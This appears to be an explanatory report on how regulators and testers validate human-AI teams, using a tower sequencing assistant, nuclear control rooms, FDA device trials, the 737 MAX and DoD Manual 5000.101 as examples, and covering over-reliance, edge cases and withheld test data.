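# Requirements for testing human-AI teams, and how knowledge limits and edge cases are specified

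## What a human-AI team is and what testing one means

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system whose joint work produces the result. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the US government, uses a similar definition and adds that the task must require the people and the AI to coordinate. Such teams are in use or in prototype in air traffic control, medicine, driving and defence. Before regulators or armed forces let a team do dangerous work, they want evidence, which has to cover the people, the software, and the situations the software can't handle well.

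### A controller and a sequencing assistant

At an airport with a single runway, a controller in the tower decides the order in which aircraft land and take off, using a column of electronic strips, one for each flight. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a prototype neural network called the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, which computes the order and puts a number on each strip. In the paper's example, a British Airways arrival is flying faster than expected, so the gap in which a KLM flight was going to take off is now too small. The assistant moves the arrival to second place, ahead of the KLM flight, marks the change with an arrow, and displays the reason if the controller asks. If she does nothing, the change takes effect after a short time.

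That last detail makes silence count as consent. On the ten-step scale of automation that the engineer Thomas Sheridan drew up, which runs from no help at all to a computer that ignores the human, this is step six: the person has a limited time to veto. (The European aviation regulator has its own scale, on which the paper puts the assistant at level 2A, "cooperative".)

The controller is the *operator*, the person who uses the system. In other settings, the operator might be a pilot, a clinician or a driver. *Verification* is checking that the system meets its written specification. If the specification requires a new order within two seconds of a speed change, and never less than the legal spacing between two aircraft, engineers can check both with recorded traffic and no controller. *Validation* is checking that the system does its job when its intended operators use it. Here, that means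 controllers who use it run the runway safely and send fewer aircraft around for a second attempt at landing. An assistant could pass verification but fail validation if its changes are correct but arrive while the controller is talking on the radio, so that she notices them only once they are in force.

Validation usually involves an *operational test*, in which typical operators use the system under realistic conditions. Testers pay the most attention to *critical tasks*, which are operator tasks where a mistake or omission could cause serious harm. Vetoing a bad sequence is a critical task that is hard to observe, because a controller who fails to veto and a controller who agrees with the proposal both take no action.

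Other terms describe the system's limits. The *operating domain* is the stated set of conditions in which the system should work; aviation and car rules call it the operational design domain. For the assistant, it might be one runway, visibility above a certain figure, and at most forty movements an hour. An *edge case* is a rare or extreme situation at or beyond the border of that domain, such as an emergency landing at the busiest hour. A *corner case* combines several such conditions, such as the same emergency in fog with a taxiway closed. An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike the data on which the developers trained the model. It can occur well inside the operating domain, since the domain may include winter operations while the training data contain hardly any snow.

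A system's *knowledge limits*, a term from the US standards institute NIST, are the boundary beyond which it was not designed to answer or does not have enough confidence in its answer. If the assistant can detect that it has reached this boundary, it can *abstain*, which means it makes no proposal and leaves the case to the controller. If it can't, the controller has to know the boundary from training, the manual, or a *model card*, a short document that describes the model's intended use, measured performance and limitations.

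### How two good parts make a poor team

An example with invented numbers shows why the team needs its own test. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 sequences and 950 are right. The controller would get 970 right if she sequenced the same traffic alone. When they work together, she corrects 10 of the 50 wrong proposals but accepts the other 40, because they look plausible and accepting them takes no effort. She also replaces 19 of the 950 right proposals with a worse order of her own. The pair produces 59 bad sequences, compared with 50 for the assistant alone and 30 for the controller alone.

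Accepting the system's output when it is wrong is *over-reliance*, and rejecting it when it is right is *under-reliance*. Write *e* for the model's error rate, *a* for the share of wrong outputs that the operator accepts and *r* for the share of right outputs that she spoils. If her corrections of wrong outputs always succeed, then

team error rate = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *r* = 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.059.

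The team beats the model only when the operator rescues more cases than she spoils, and here she rescues 10 and spoils 19.

Separate tests of the controller and the assistant would not reveal the 80% acceptance rate, because checking a ready-made answer under time pressure is a different task from producing one. Testers have to measure that rate by observing controllers as they use the assistant. A designer who had only the separate results might multiply the two error rates, 5% by 3%, and expect one or two errors in a thousand to slip past both. That calculation assumes that the controller overlooks a wrong proposal as rarely as she makes a mistake of her own.

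In the same example, knowing the assistant's limits can reduce the team's errors. Suppose 30 of the assistant's 50 errors fall among 60 proposals it makes while ploughs are clearing snow. If the controller knows this and sequences those 60 by hand, with her usual 3% error rate, the team's total drops from 59 errors to about 36. The team then makes fewer errors than the assistant alone, but still more than the controller alone.

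The National Academies make the general point that a team's performance is not the sum of its members' performances. Their committee doubts the common assumption that a human-AI team will outperform either the human or the AI working alone. It judges that this will happen only if people can understand and predict what the system does, trust it to the right degree, use its input to make accurate decisions, and exert control over it in time. The controller in the example doesn't trust the system to the right degree, and the short veto window may also leave her too little time to exert control.

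### Which documents bind whom

Whether anyone has to run such a test depends on the document, and some of the most detailed ones bind nobody.

In US civil aviation, section 25.1302 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires cockpit equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene. NASA's Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, note that this rule and related ones are written on the assumption that the aircraft is a tool of the pilots, who are responsible for its safe operation. They also describe two industry standards, ARP4754B and ARP4761A, which authorities recognise as a way to comply with the separate rule on equipment failure. Analysts who follow these standards must describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure. Neogi and colleagues found no well-established industry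 document on how to validate these expectations, and manufacturers use their own internal processes.

The European Union's AI Act is also law, and covers far more than aviation. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications that translate the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation terms, in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The trade site Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to carry the framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA describes its earlier Concept Paper, whose second issue dates from March 2024, as guidance. HAIKU, the EU research project behind the tower assistant, has written 165 requirements of its own, which are optional for design teams.

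The US military falls in between. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is binding on the department's own components when they test AI-enabled systems, but not on a firm selling software to a civilian tower. It calls for evaluation of the AI model, the "human-machine team" and the system as a whole. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature, which is a large exclusion by now. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier tests, during development, and is only guidance. Slides from CSIAC (2025), an information centre of the department, explain that instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks set out how to do it.

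| Document | Force | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 25.1302 | Law, United States | The operator's information and controls |
| AI Act | Law, European Union | The AI system and human oversight of it |
| Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 | Binding internal policy | The model and the whole team |
| ARP4754B and ARP4761A | Industry standards | The equipment, with the crew's expected response to failures |
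| EASA Notice 2025-07 | Proposal | The model, with human factors |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | The model and the team, by level of autonomy |
| Department of Defense guidebook | Guidance | The AI-enabled system during development |
| HAIKU requirements | Voluntary | The whole team |

### The dispute over the word "teaming"

Not everyone accepts that a controller and a neural network make a team. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a plan with no regulatory force, lists "Avoid Personification" as a guiding principle and tells readers to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer. One reason is that when automation takes over a pilot's work, responsibility for that work moves to the designer, and calling the software a colleague suggests that it could share that responsibility. The other is that a pilot who thinks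 of the system as a person will expect it to fail the way people do, but it fails differently. Under the roadmap, AI can therefore perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, and the pilot has to understand that it is not a person they can reason or negotiate with. European usage differs sharply, since EASA's level 2B describes a system that can negotiate with its human colleagues.

Kaliardos (2022), in *Enough Fluff*, a conference paper by an FAA author, considers human-AI teams from the standpoint of design approval. Descriptions of human-automation teams tend to include mutual trust, shared awareness and shared understanding, and he asks what it would mean for a system to have any of these. An approval authority needs functions it can evaluate. Under FAA guidance, "situation awareness" is already not enough to describe the purpose of a cockpit display. The maker of a display of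 nearby traffic has to state how pilots will use it, for example to help them spot other aircraft through the window or prepare for a manoeuvre. He also observes that "automation" fits the National Academies' four conditions just as well as "AI" does, and argues that people should therefore stop presenting old requirements as new ones. It also means that older methods of testing people with equipment should apply to much of the problem.

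Another objection concerns users. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman expects the word to mislead and disappoint them, and prefers "supertools" or "active appliances". The National Academies describe his objection and then respond to it.

The committee keeps the word "team" because the members' work is interdependent. A soldier relies on a helmet and a map, but neither has a role that adapts to what the soldier does, so they are not team members. An AI system can have such a role, and the more capable it is, the more coordination the work needs. The committee answers the objection that "team" treats a machine as a person's equal by saying that team members need not be equal in authority or responsibility, and that soldiers have long worked alongside animals. It concedes that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being effective teammates. Pritchett gives an engineer's version of the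 argument in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, saying that designers have to coordinate the human and machine roles explicitly, which is harder than dividing up the functions and building each part separately. Neogi and colleagues add that people start to cooperate socially with a machine when it interacts fluidly and appears to act on its own.

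That observation supports the FAA's case as much as the committee's. If operators start treating the assistant as a colleague, banning the word from official documents won't stop them, and testers need to find out what false expectations follow. Kaliardos seems clearly right about how to write a requirement. Testers can't score "shared understanding" until it is defined as something observable, such as whether the controller can predict the assistant's next change. The committee has the stronger argument about what to test, because the 59 bad sequences arise from the pair working together. The thin definition at the start, people and a system whose joint work produces the result, is still usable despite both objections because it doesn't attribute human qualities to the machine.

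A more practical problem is that the word "team" covers many different arrangements. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted the experimental studies in 53 papers by features such as who leads and how far each member depends on the others. They found five main types of team, plus eight studies that fitted no group. The most common job for the human, in 18 of 54 studies, was to accept or reject the AI's recommendation, which is roughly the tower controller's position. But many of the experiments used games, including *Overcooked* and *Rocket League*, and Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer freely from one type of team to another. Anyone applying a result about "human-AI teams" to a tower therefore needs to check what the people in the experiment were doing.

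### Four approaches and three disputed questions

Regulators, test agencies and engineers use four approaches, often in combination. They can test the whole team, with representative operators doing the real job. They can define the operating domain and cover it with test cases. They can document the system's limits so that operators know when not to rely on it. Or they can build the system to detect cases beyond its limits and hand them over to a person.

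How well any of this works depends on three questions that are still disputed. The first is whether operators act on stated limits when they are busy. The second is whether testers can find the edge cases that matter before they arise in service. The third is how much of a validation still holds after the developer changes the model, since it describes only one version of the system at the time of the test.

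## Testing people and equipment together: control rooms, medical devices and cockpits

Testing the whole team is the oldest of the four approaches. Regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices and aircraft developed it for control panels, infusion pumps and autopilots, most of which contain no AI.

The best argument for testing people and equipment together is that nobody can reliably predict operators' mistakes from a design on paper. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before they go on sale, says in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, and that many errors come to light only when someone watches people use the device. An engineer can look up how often a type of valve sticks, but there are no records of how often nurses confuse two buttons on a new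 pump. Interviewing users afterwards isn't enough, because, as the FDA warns, a participant may make several errors and have no complaints if she never noticed them. The controller in the earlier example couldn't have reported the 40 wrong sequences she accepted, since she thought they were right.

The weakness of a trial is that it covers only the situations the testers put into it. Much of the detail in the three procedures below is about which situations to include and what counts as passing.

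### Nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and its staff review how each applicant has designed the control room for the people who work there. Their criteria come from *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), better known as NUREG-0711 and now in its third revision. Its main test is *integrated system validation*, in which complete crews run a simulated plant with the final displays, controls and procedures. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) worked out the method in *Integrated System Validation*, when the NRC was preparing to review advanced reactor designs.

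A plant can get into far more states than anyone can simulate, so the applicant starts by choosing a sample of situations. The sample varies the condition of the plant, the crew's tasks, and circumstances known to make people perform worse, such as fatigue or a sudden rise in workload. It must include start-up, shutdown, and abnormal events, including failed instruments, failed displays, and accidents such as a loss of coolant. The plant's probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the combinations of failures that contribute most to the risk of an accident, helps identify the human actions that matter most. NRC reviewers check that the applicant hasn't filled the sample with scenarios that are easy to run, familiar to the crew, or certain to end well.

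Before the trial, engineers verify that the control room has every display and control operators need for their tasks, and that each one follows the design guidelines. Then the crews run the scenarios on a simulator that closely reproduces the control room and the plant's responses. People who helped design the control room can't serve on the crews, because they know too much about it.

The applicant has to decide in advance which measures are pass/fail and which are diagnostic. In an invented example, a crew must restore cooling water within 20 minutes of losing a pump. The time is a pass/fail measure, while the crew's workload ratings and answers to questions about the state of the plant are diagnostic. If one crew takes 25 minutes, the applicant can't call the design validated until it has resolved the failure. The diagnostic data help the applicant find out whether the crew missed an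 alarm, misread a display or had too much to do. If another crew finishes in 19 minutes but reports a workload so high that one more fault would have delayed them, they pass, but the applicant still has to look into the workload problem.

This distinction would be useful in the tower, where a controller who agrees with the assistant looks the same as one who is not paying attention. A pass/fail measure might be whether two aircraft ever come closer than the legal spacing, and a diagnostic measure might be how soon the controller looks at a strip that has changed. A controller who accepts good sequences without looking will pass every scenario in which the assistant is right. Only the diagnostic measure will show that she would probably have accepted a bad sequence too.

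The 2012 text of NUREG-0711 has no criteria specific to machine learning. An applicant who put an AI adviser in a control room would still have to validate it with crews, and the logic of the sampling suggests including the adviser's failures among the abnormal conditions. Choosing which failures to simulate would be difficult because, unlike a pressure gauge, which can stick, read high, read low or go dead, a neural network can give plausible but wrong advice in ways that nobody has listed.

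### Medical devices

The FDA's procedure is guidance, so a manufacturer can satisfy the law in another way, but it is very specific about the trial. The international standard, IEC 62366-1, follows a similar sequence. It bases the final test on hazard-related use scenarios, which are sequences of use that could lead to harm, and doesn't set a number of participants. The FDA revised its guidance in August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the revision brought the definitions closer to IEC 62366-1 and moved the advice on reports to another document, but left the central process intact. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) also found no fundamental change to what the agency expects of a validation test.

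A manufacturer first describes the users, the places where they will use the device, and everything they will see, hear or touch, including the packaging. It then draws up a *use-related risk analysis*, a table of the tasks users perform, the errors they could make in each, and the harm that could follow. It identifies the critical tasks by how severe the harm could be, not by how often users are likely to make errors.

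Manufacturers run small tests during development to find where people get confused, and then try to remove the hazard. The preferred remedy is to change the design, for example by using a connector that fits only the right port. Protective measures such as alarms come next. Written warnings and training come last, because users forget them and the manual may not be at hand. One of the FDA's examples of a design change is automating a function that people tend to get wrong. This works well if the automation is reliable, but a model that errs in 5% of cases replaces one critical task with another, checking the model, which the manufacturer has to add to the risk analysis.

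The final trial, *human factors validation*, uses the finished interface and covers all the critical tasks. It usually takes place under simulated use, for example on a manikin, with any dim light, competing alarms or interruptions found in the real setting. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a device for both nurses and patients needs at least 30. With rare exceptions, the manufacturer's employees can't take part. Participants receive the same training as real users, followed by a break before the test, in some cases only for lunch, because people forget what they learn. They can consult the manual, but the tester must not tell them to. The tester also can't ask them to think aloud, a common technique in earlier tests, because real users don't work that way.

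Testers record both errors and close calls, in which a participant makes a mistake but corrects it before it causes harm. They can't observe some knowledge in a simulation, such as knowing never to use a device in oxygen-rich air, so they check it afterwards with open questions. They could use the same method to find out whether a clinician knows when an AI system's output is unreliable, though a correct answer would not show that the clinician will act on that knowledge during a shift.

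The FDA sets no pass mark for these tests, but it wants results free of errors that could cause serious harm and that a better interface could prevent. It describes two hypothetical cases to explain how it judges the errors that remain. In one, three participants start to purge an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. They say in interviews that the purge options on the screen confused them, and two participants who didn't make the error mention the same problem. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the error. In the other, several participants skip the disinfectant wipe before they prick a finger for a blood glucose test. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but they don't normally use a wipe. Further changes to the interface probably wouldn't help, and the benefits of the meter outweigh the risk, so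 the FDA would accept the remaining risk. It does not accept a promise to fix a known flaw in the next version, or a plan for extra training without data showing that the training works.

Over-reliance on an AI system could resemble either case. If clinicians accept a wrong output because the screen makes it look certain, the manufacturer can change the screen. If they accept it because checking takes time, and say in the interview that they know they should check, the manufacturer might argue that this habit is like skipping the wipe. That argument should be hard to win while the manufacturer still has design changes to try, such as hiding the system's answer until clinicians have recorded their own.

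For rare events, the FDA recommends including critical tasks that seldom occur if the possible harm is severe enough. It concedes that infrequent but hazardous scenarios can be difficult to identify. (The FDA's term "abnormal use" means something different, namely deliberate misuse that no reasonable interface could prevent.)

Manufacturers submit new test results to the FDA for only some device changes. In May 2026 the agency finished separate guidance on what manufacturers should submit, and its staff explained it at a public meeting, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). If a change leaves the interface, users, uses, environment, training and labelling the same, the manufacturer submits only a conclusion and a short summary. If it affects any of these but no critical task, the manufacturer submits a written rationale. A change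 that affects critical tasks may require a full report with new test results, although Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, notes that a rationale can be enough if objective evidence shows that the existing safeguards still work.

One of the FDA's examples is software that detects gastrointestinal lesions. If the manufacturer improves detection and leaves the interface alone, a summary is enough. The rates at which doctors accept wrong outputs and reject right ones depend on the model's errors as well as on the screen, so this rule makes sense only if the sole concern is whether doctors can read the screen. If the new version finds more lesions but also raises more false alarms, doctors may start to dismiss its correct findings. The FDA's own list of sample errors includes a user who ignores an overheating warning because the device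 has given so many false alarms before. FDA staff added at the meeting that the categories determine what a manufacturer submits and don't lower the standard of testing behind it.

### What fifteen participants can reveal

Fifteen people may seem too few to support a claim about safety. Suppose a problem affects a share *p* of users. Each participant then has a probability of 1 − *p* of avoiding it, and if participants behave independently, all *n* of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one participant reveals the problem is therefore

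1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of users affected | Chance that 15 participants reveal the problem | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.5% | 14 |
| 10% | 79.4% | 29 |
| 5% | 53.7% | 59 |
| 1% | 14.0% | 299 |

A test with 15 participants will almost certainly reveal a screen that confuses one user in five, but it has only slightly better than an even chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in twenty. A test without any errors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even if 18% of users were prone to an error, all 15 participants would avoid it about one time in twenty. In a control room, the whole crew counts as one participant, so large samples are harder to get. A test with six crews would have a 74% chance of revealing a problem that affects one crew in five.

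One defence of the FDA's minimum is that the trial is meant to find the causes of errors, not measure their rates. One close call with a clear explanation can justify a redesign. Interviews also catch problems that the formula misses, such as the confusion of the two participants who didn't understand the purge screen but didn't make the error. The agency says that some types of device need more than 15 participants.

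For AI systems, though, adding participants is an inefficient way to detect over-reliance, because a controller can only show it if the assistant makes a mistake during her test. Suppose one kind of wrong sequence turns up in 1% of sessions, and controllers accept it 80% of the time. Then *p* in the formula is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, and testers have only an 11% chance of seeing the problem in 15 ordinary sessions. If they plant the wrong sequence in every session, *p* rises to 0.8 and they are practically certain to see it. They also get a rough estimate of the acceptance rate.

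Planting errors is therefore the only practical way to test for over-reliance with so few people. But a controller who meets three bad sequences in an hour will become suspicious and start checking, which she might not do after six months of good advice. The FDA similarly cautions that participants in tests during development may be unrealistically careful. Testers can also plant only the errors they have thought of, so very rare failures need other methods.

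### Cockpits

Aviation regulators leave the manufacturer more choice about how much to test. The European rule is CS 25.1302, and the American rule has the same number in the federal code. FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) introduced the American rule to minimise crew errors and help crews detect and manage those they make. eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* applies to each piece of equipment individually and in combination with the others. A display that works alone can therefore fail to comply if its alerts compete with those of another system.

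To comply, a manufacturer lists what the equipment does and what the crew has to do with it, then considers how new, complex and closely integrated the system is. For a familiar display, an analysis or a statement of its similarity to an approved design may be enough. A new and complex system needs trials with pilots in a simulator or an aircraft. In its parallel guidance for helicopters, *CS 27.1301 Function and installation*, EASA notes that judgements about compliance can vary with these three factors and offers a structured approach to make those judgements more consistent.

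EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes, published alongside *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, covers both normal and non-normal conditions. It lets the manufacturer assume a qualified crew trained on the equipment, which is fair because airlines do train their pilots. But the guidance does not cover crew training itself, so a manufacturer could show that a warning works for pilots who know what it means without anyone on the design side checking whether the pilots who eventually fly the aircraft know it.

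CS 25.1302 has no separate provisions for AI, which EASA covers in its Concept Paper and its 2025 proposal. A neural network that advised pilots would still have to behave predictably and let them intervene. Predictability is the harder requirement to meet, because pilots have to be able to predict what the system will do from what they can see in the cockpit, and even its developers may not be able to predict how it will respond to unfamiliar input.

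### The 737 MAX and the missing alerts

Under the separate rule on equipment failure, analysts rely on expectations of how the crew will respond, and two accidents showed how badly wrong those expectations can be. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pitched too steeply into the airflow. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, faulty sensor data activated MCAS when it wasn't needed, and both aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

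Boeing had assumed that if MCAS moved the aircraft's tail surface by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and stop it with a procedure they already knew. It tested this with pilots in a simulator, but *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found that the tests simulated the unwanted movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. In the real flights, that failure also set off other alerts, including the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Aerospace America quotes the NTSB's conclusion that multiple alerts can increase pilots' workload, and that this combination didn't prompt the crews to carry out the right procedure immediately.

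The MCAS case is evidence that putting real pilots in a simulator is not enough. Boeing's tests reproduced the effect of a failure without its cause, so they left out the cause's other effects. A trial with the full set of alerts might well have exposed the problem, so the case doesn't show that trials with real operators are useless. MCAS was not AI, and NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

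Testers could easily repeat this mistake with the tower assistant. They might put a wrong number on a strip and see whether the controller notices. In service, the wrong number might come from a faulty speed reading that also triggers a false conflict alarm and makes a pilot call in to ask what is going on. A better test is to feed the faulty reading into the whole system, so the controller faces all the consequences at once.

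Boeing's method did not obviously break the rules. According to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), FAA guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots' responses without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), a similar reassessment of most other passenger planes and "robust tools and methods" for validating assumptions about how pilots will handle dangerous failures. Neogi and colleagues found that this gap remained six years later.

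### What the FDA adds for AI

In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice in medical devices. Under one of them, when a person is in the loop, developers should consider human factors and whether people can interpret the model's outputs, and should focus on the performance of the human-AI team rather than the model in isolation. The principle supports testing the whole team but does not specify a procedure, a number of participants or a measure of success.

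The FDA's main guidance on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), includes an appendix on usability evaluation and an example model card. It has been a draft since January 2025, and the agency put it on the B-list of its agenda for final guidance, below its first priorities. For now, manufacturers of AI-enabled devices have to work mainly from the general human factors guidance.

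That guidance is hard to apply to over-reliance. Its 2016 definition of a use error covers an action, or lack of action, that the manufacturer did not expect and that leads to a result the user did not expect, unless device failure was the only cause. Suppose an AI system reports that a scan is clear when it contains a tumour, and a radiologist accepts the report. If the manufacturer expected her to check the scan herself, she has made a use error, which belongs in the human factors trial. If the manufacturer expected her to rely on the report, the error counts as a model error, and the manufacturer would look for it in the accuracy tests, which may not involve a radiologist. It is sensible to count accepted errors in both cases, because the harm to the patient is the same.

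Generative AI makes a full trial even harder. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it, with comments due by 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper is not draft guidance and sets no requirements. The FDA starts from the premise that nobody can test every input to a device that accepts open-ended questions. It is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify, with benchmarks of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour, followed by "clinical confirmation" under real or representative conditions. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also asking whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The FDA acknowledges in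 the paper that some users may not recognise incorrect outputs and may be harmed by relying on them.

How much of this would test the team depends on the form of clinical confirmation. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from old patient records and "shadow deployment", in which the device typically runs alongside normal care without influencing it, to a prospective study. Old records and shadow deployment can show how often the model is wrong, but not how many of its errors a clinician would accept.

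## Requirements written for human-AI teams in the US military and European aviation

The procedures for control rooms, medical devices and cockpits work best when testers know how the equipment can fail, which is harder to establish for a neural network. The US military and European aviation bodies have rewritten whole-team testing to account for this. The binding American rules let testers set nearly all the numbers. The European texts cover people in more detail, but none is binding yet.

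### What military testers must learn about operators

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024. In July 2026, the official list of manuals, the US Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included it under the department's new name, with the original date and no amendments. However, the department revised its general instruction on buying systems, to which the manual refers, in April 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the department's acquisition university.

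If the US Air Force bought the sequencing assistant for its airfield towers, an operational test agency independent of the developer would have to evaluate it. The director of operational test and evaluation would have to approve any departure from the manual if the purchase were on the Pentagon's oversight list.

Paragraph 3.3.a(3) covers people and the system together. Testers first identify what the system, including the human, should do, how it should do it, and what might prevent it from doing so. They measure how often the system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how fast it responds. They also examine usability. These checks are all familiar from testing conventional equipment, but some of the other items relate more directly to AI.

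One is how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions across its "operating envelope", including when it leaves its "expected performance envelope". The manual's glossary defines neither term. The first plausibly means the operating domain, and the second the range of results testers expect there, such as at most five wrong sequences in a hundred. Testers could measure predictability by pausing a simulation after an event and asking the controller which order the assistant will propose.

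In an invented trial, testers pause 30 times while the assistant is working normally and 10 times while snow clearance is making its proposals worse. The controller predicts correctly 27 times out of 30 in normal conditions and 4 times out of 10 in snow. Her combined score of 31 out of 40, or 78%, looks respectable even though she usually mispredicts the assistant in snow, when she most needs to be right. Testers therefore need to score the two conditions separately, but the manual does not give them a method.

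Testers must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. These are different abilities. *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) describes a long-standing problem with automation in which people who monitor it are slow to notice that they need to intervene, and then need more time to work out what state the system is in. Suppose the controller has 20 seconds to veto a change. She notices it after 9 seconds and needs another 14 to see why it is wrong, so she is 3 seconds too late. If testers record only that she failed to veto it, they won't know whether to make the change easier to notice, explain it more clearly or allow more time.

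Another item is the instructions and resources users receive to operate, maintain and support the system. This gives testers a reason to check whether the controller's handbook mentions snow clearance, and whether reading it changes what controllers do. The manual also requires model cards, but for "stakeholders" in general, who may never operate the system.

Two of the manual's measures, confidence and workload, are weaker than they look. Testers must evaluate the "existence of confidence" between the user and the system, but the controller who accepted 40 wrong sequences was confident in the system. It would be better to measure the National Academies' condition, that people trust the system to the right degree. The manual defines workload as how much work the *system* can handle. It covers the operator's mental workload only indirectly, through a general provision for cognitive and physiological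 assessments of operators to inform the system's development. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, the EUROCONTROL paper on the tower assistant, notes that pilots may worry about recordings of their heart rate or brain activity, because these could cast doubt on the medical fitness they need to keep their licences.

### Test data that the developers never see

The manual's most important addition to older methods is how it divides data between developers and testers. Developers train a model on a *training dataset* and adjust its settings with a *validation dataset*, a term unrelated to validation by operators. They share a *test dataset* with the testers so that both sides evaluate the model consistently. The testers also keep an *independent test dataset*, which has no examples in common with the others and is never shown to the developers.

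Withholding test data prevents developers from fitting the model to it, even by accident. If they build 20 versions of the sequencing assistant and deliver the one that scores best on the shared data, some of its lead will be luck, because it happened to suit those cases. Testing that version on the withheld data gives a fairer score. The office that buys the system must work with the test organisations to appoint a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test data.

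The independent set must represent real operations, draw on existing scenarios such as those the military uses for planning, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It may contain real data, synthetic data or both. Besides cases like those in the training data, it must include out-of-distribution samples, to show how well the model performs under varied and changing conditions. It should also grow over time.

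The manual does not specify what share of the set should be out of distribution, and this can decide the result. Suppose the assistant gets 95% of familiar cases right and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If a tenth of the cases are unfamiliar, its overall score is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

If three tenths are unfamiliar, the score drops to

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%.

The same model passes one exam and fails the other if the pass mark is 90%. Scoring familiar and unfamiliar cases separately would avoid the problem, as long as testers have enough unfamiliar cases. If a model scores 60% on 100 unfamiliar cases, its true score could easily be ten points higher or lower.

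Testing the model on a dataset doesn't show how operators respond to its errors. In the example, testers can use the withheld data to find that the assistant gets 40 of every 100 unfamiliar cases wrong. If controllers accept 80% of its wrong proposals, 32 of those errors will reach the runway, but testers can find that out only by showing controllers the cases. The manual doesn't explicitly require testers to reuse the withheld data with controllers, but it would be a good source of errors to plant. The errors would be more realistic than ones a tester makes up because they come from the model itself, and neither the developers nor the controllers would have seen them before.

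### Simulating rare and dangerous conditions

Before testing begins, planners write an overall test strategy, which must include a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming. The requirement is one line long and doesn't list what the teaming strategy should contain. Military planners have no equivalent of the nuclear reviewers' criteria for sampling scenarios, so they have to work out a plan from the provisions on operators and data.

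The test strategy must also include simulation, partly to test "infrequent and dangerous conditions", such as a near-collision on a runway. The military combines *live* exercises, in which real people use real equipment, with *virtual* exercises, in which real people use simulated equipment, and *constructive* exercises, in which software simulates the people as well. A tower trial could combine a real controller and console with virtual aircraft flown by pilots in simulators and constructive traffic run entirely by software. This would let testers explore failures and degraded conditions safely.

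The manual requires testers to evaluate the model together with the components around it, and to evaluate the consequences of possible errors. Testing this way could also avoid the flaw in Boeing's 737 MAX tests, which left out the other alerts that a sensor failure sets off.

Testers must show that a simulation is accurate enough before they rely on it. The manual applies this check to the performance of the system and the realism of the environment, but not to the realism of simulated operators' behaviour. It does call for planning on how people fit into the simulation. If a programmer assumes that simulated controllers accept 10% of wrong sequences, when real ones accept 80%, a million simulated hours will produce a precise but wrong estimate of the team's performance. Constructive simulation is useful for finding situations in which the assistant fails, but testers then need real controllers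 to find out what happens after it fails.

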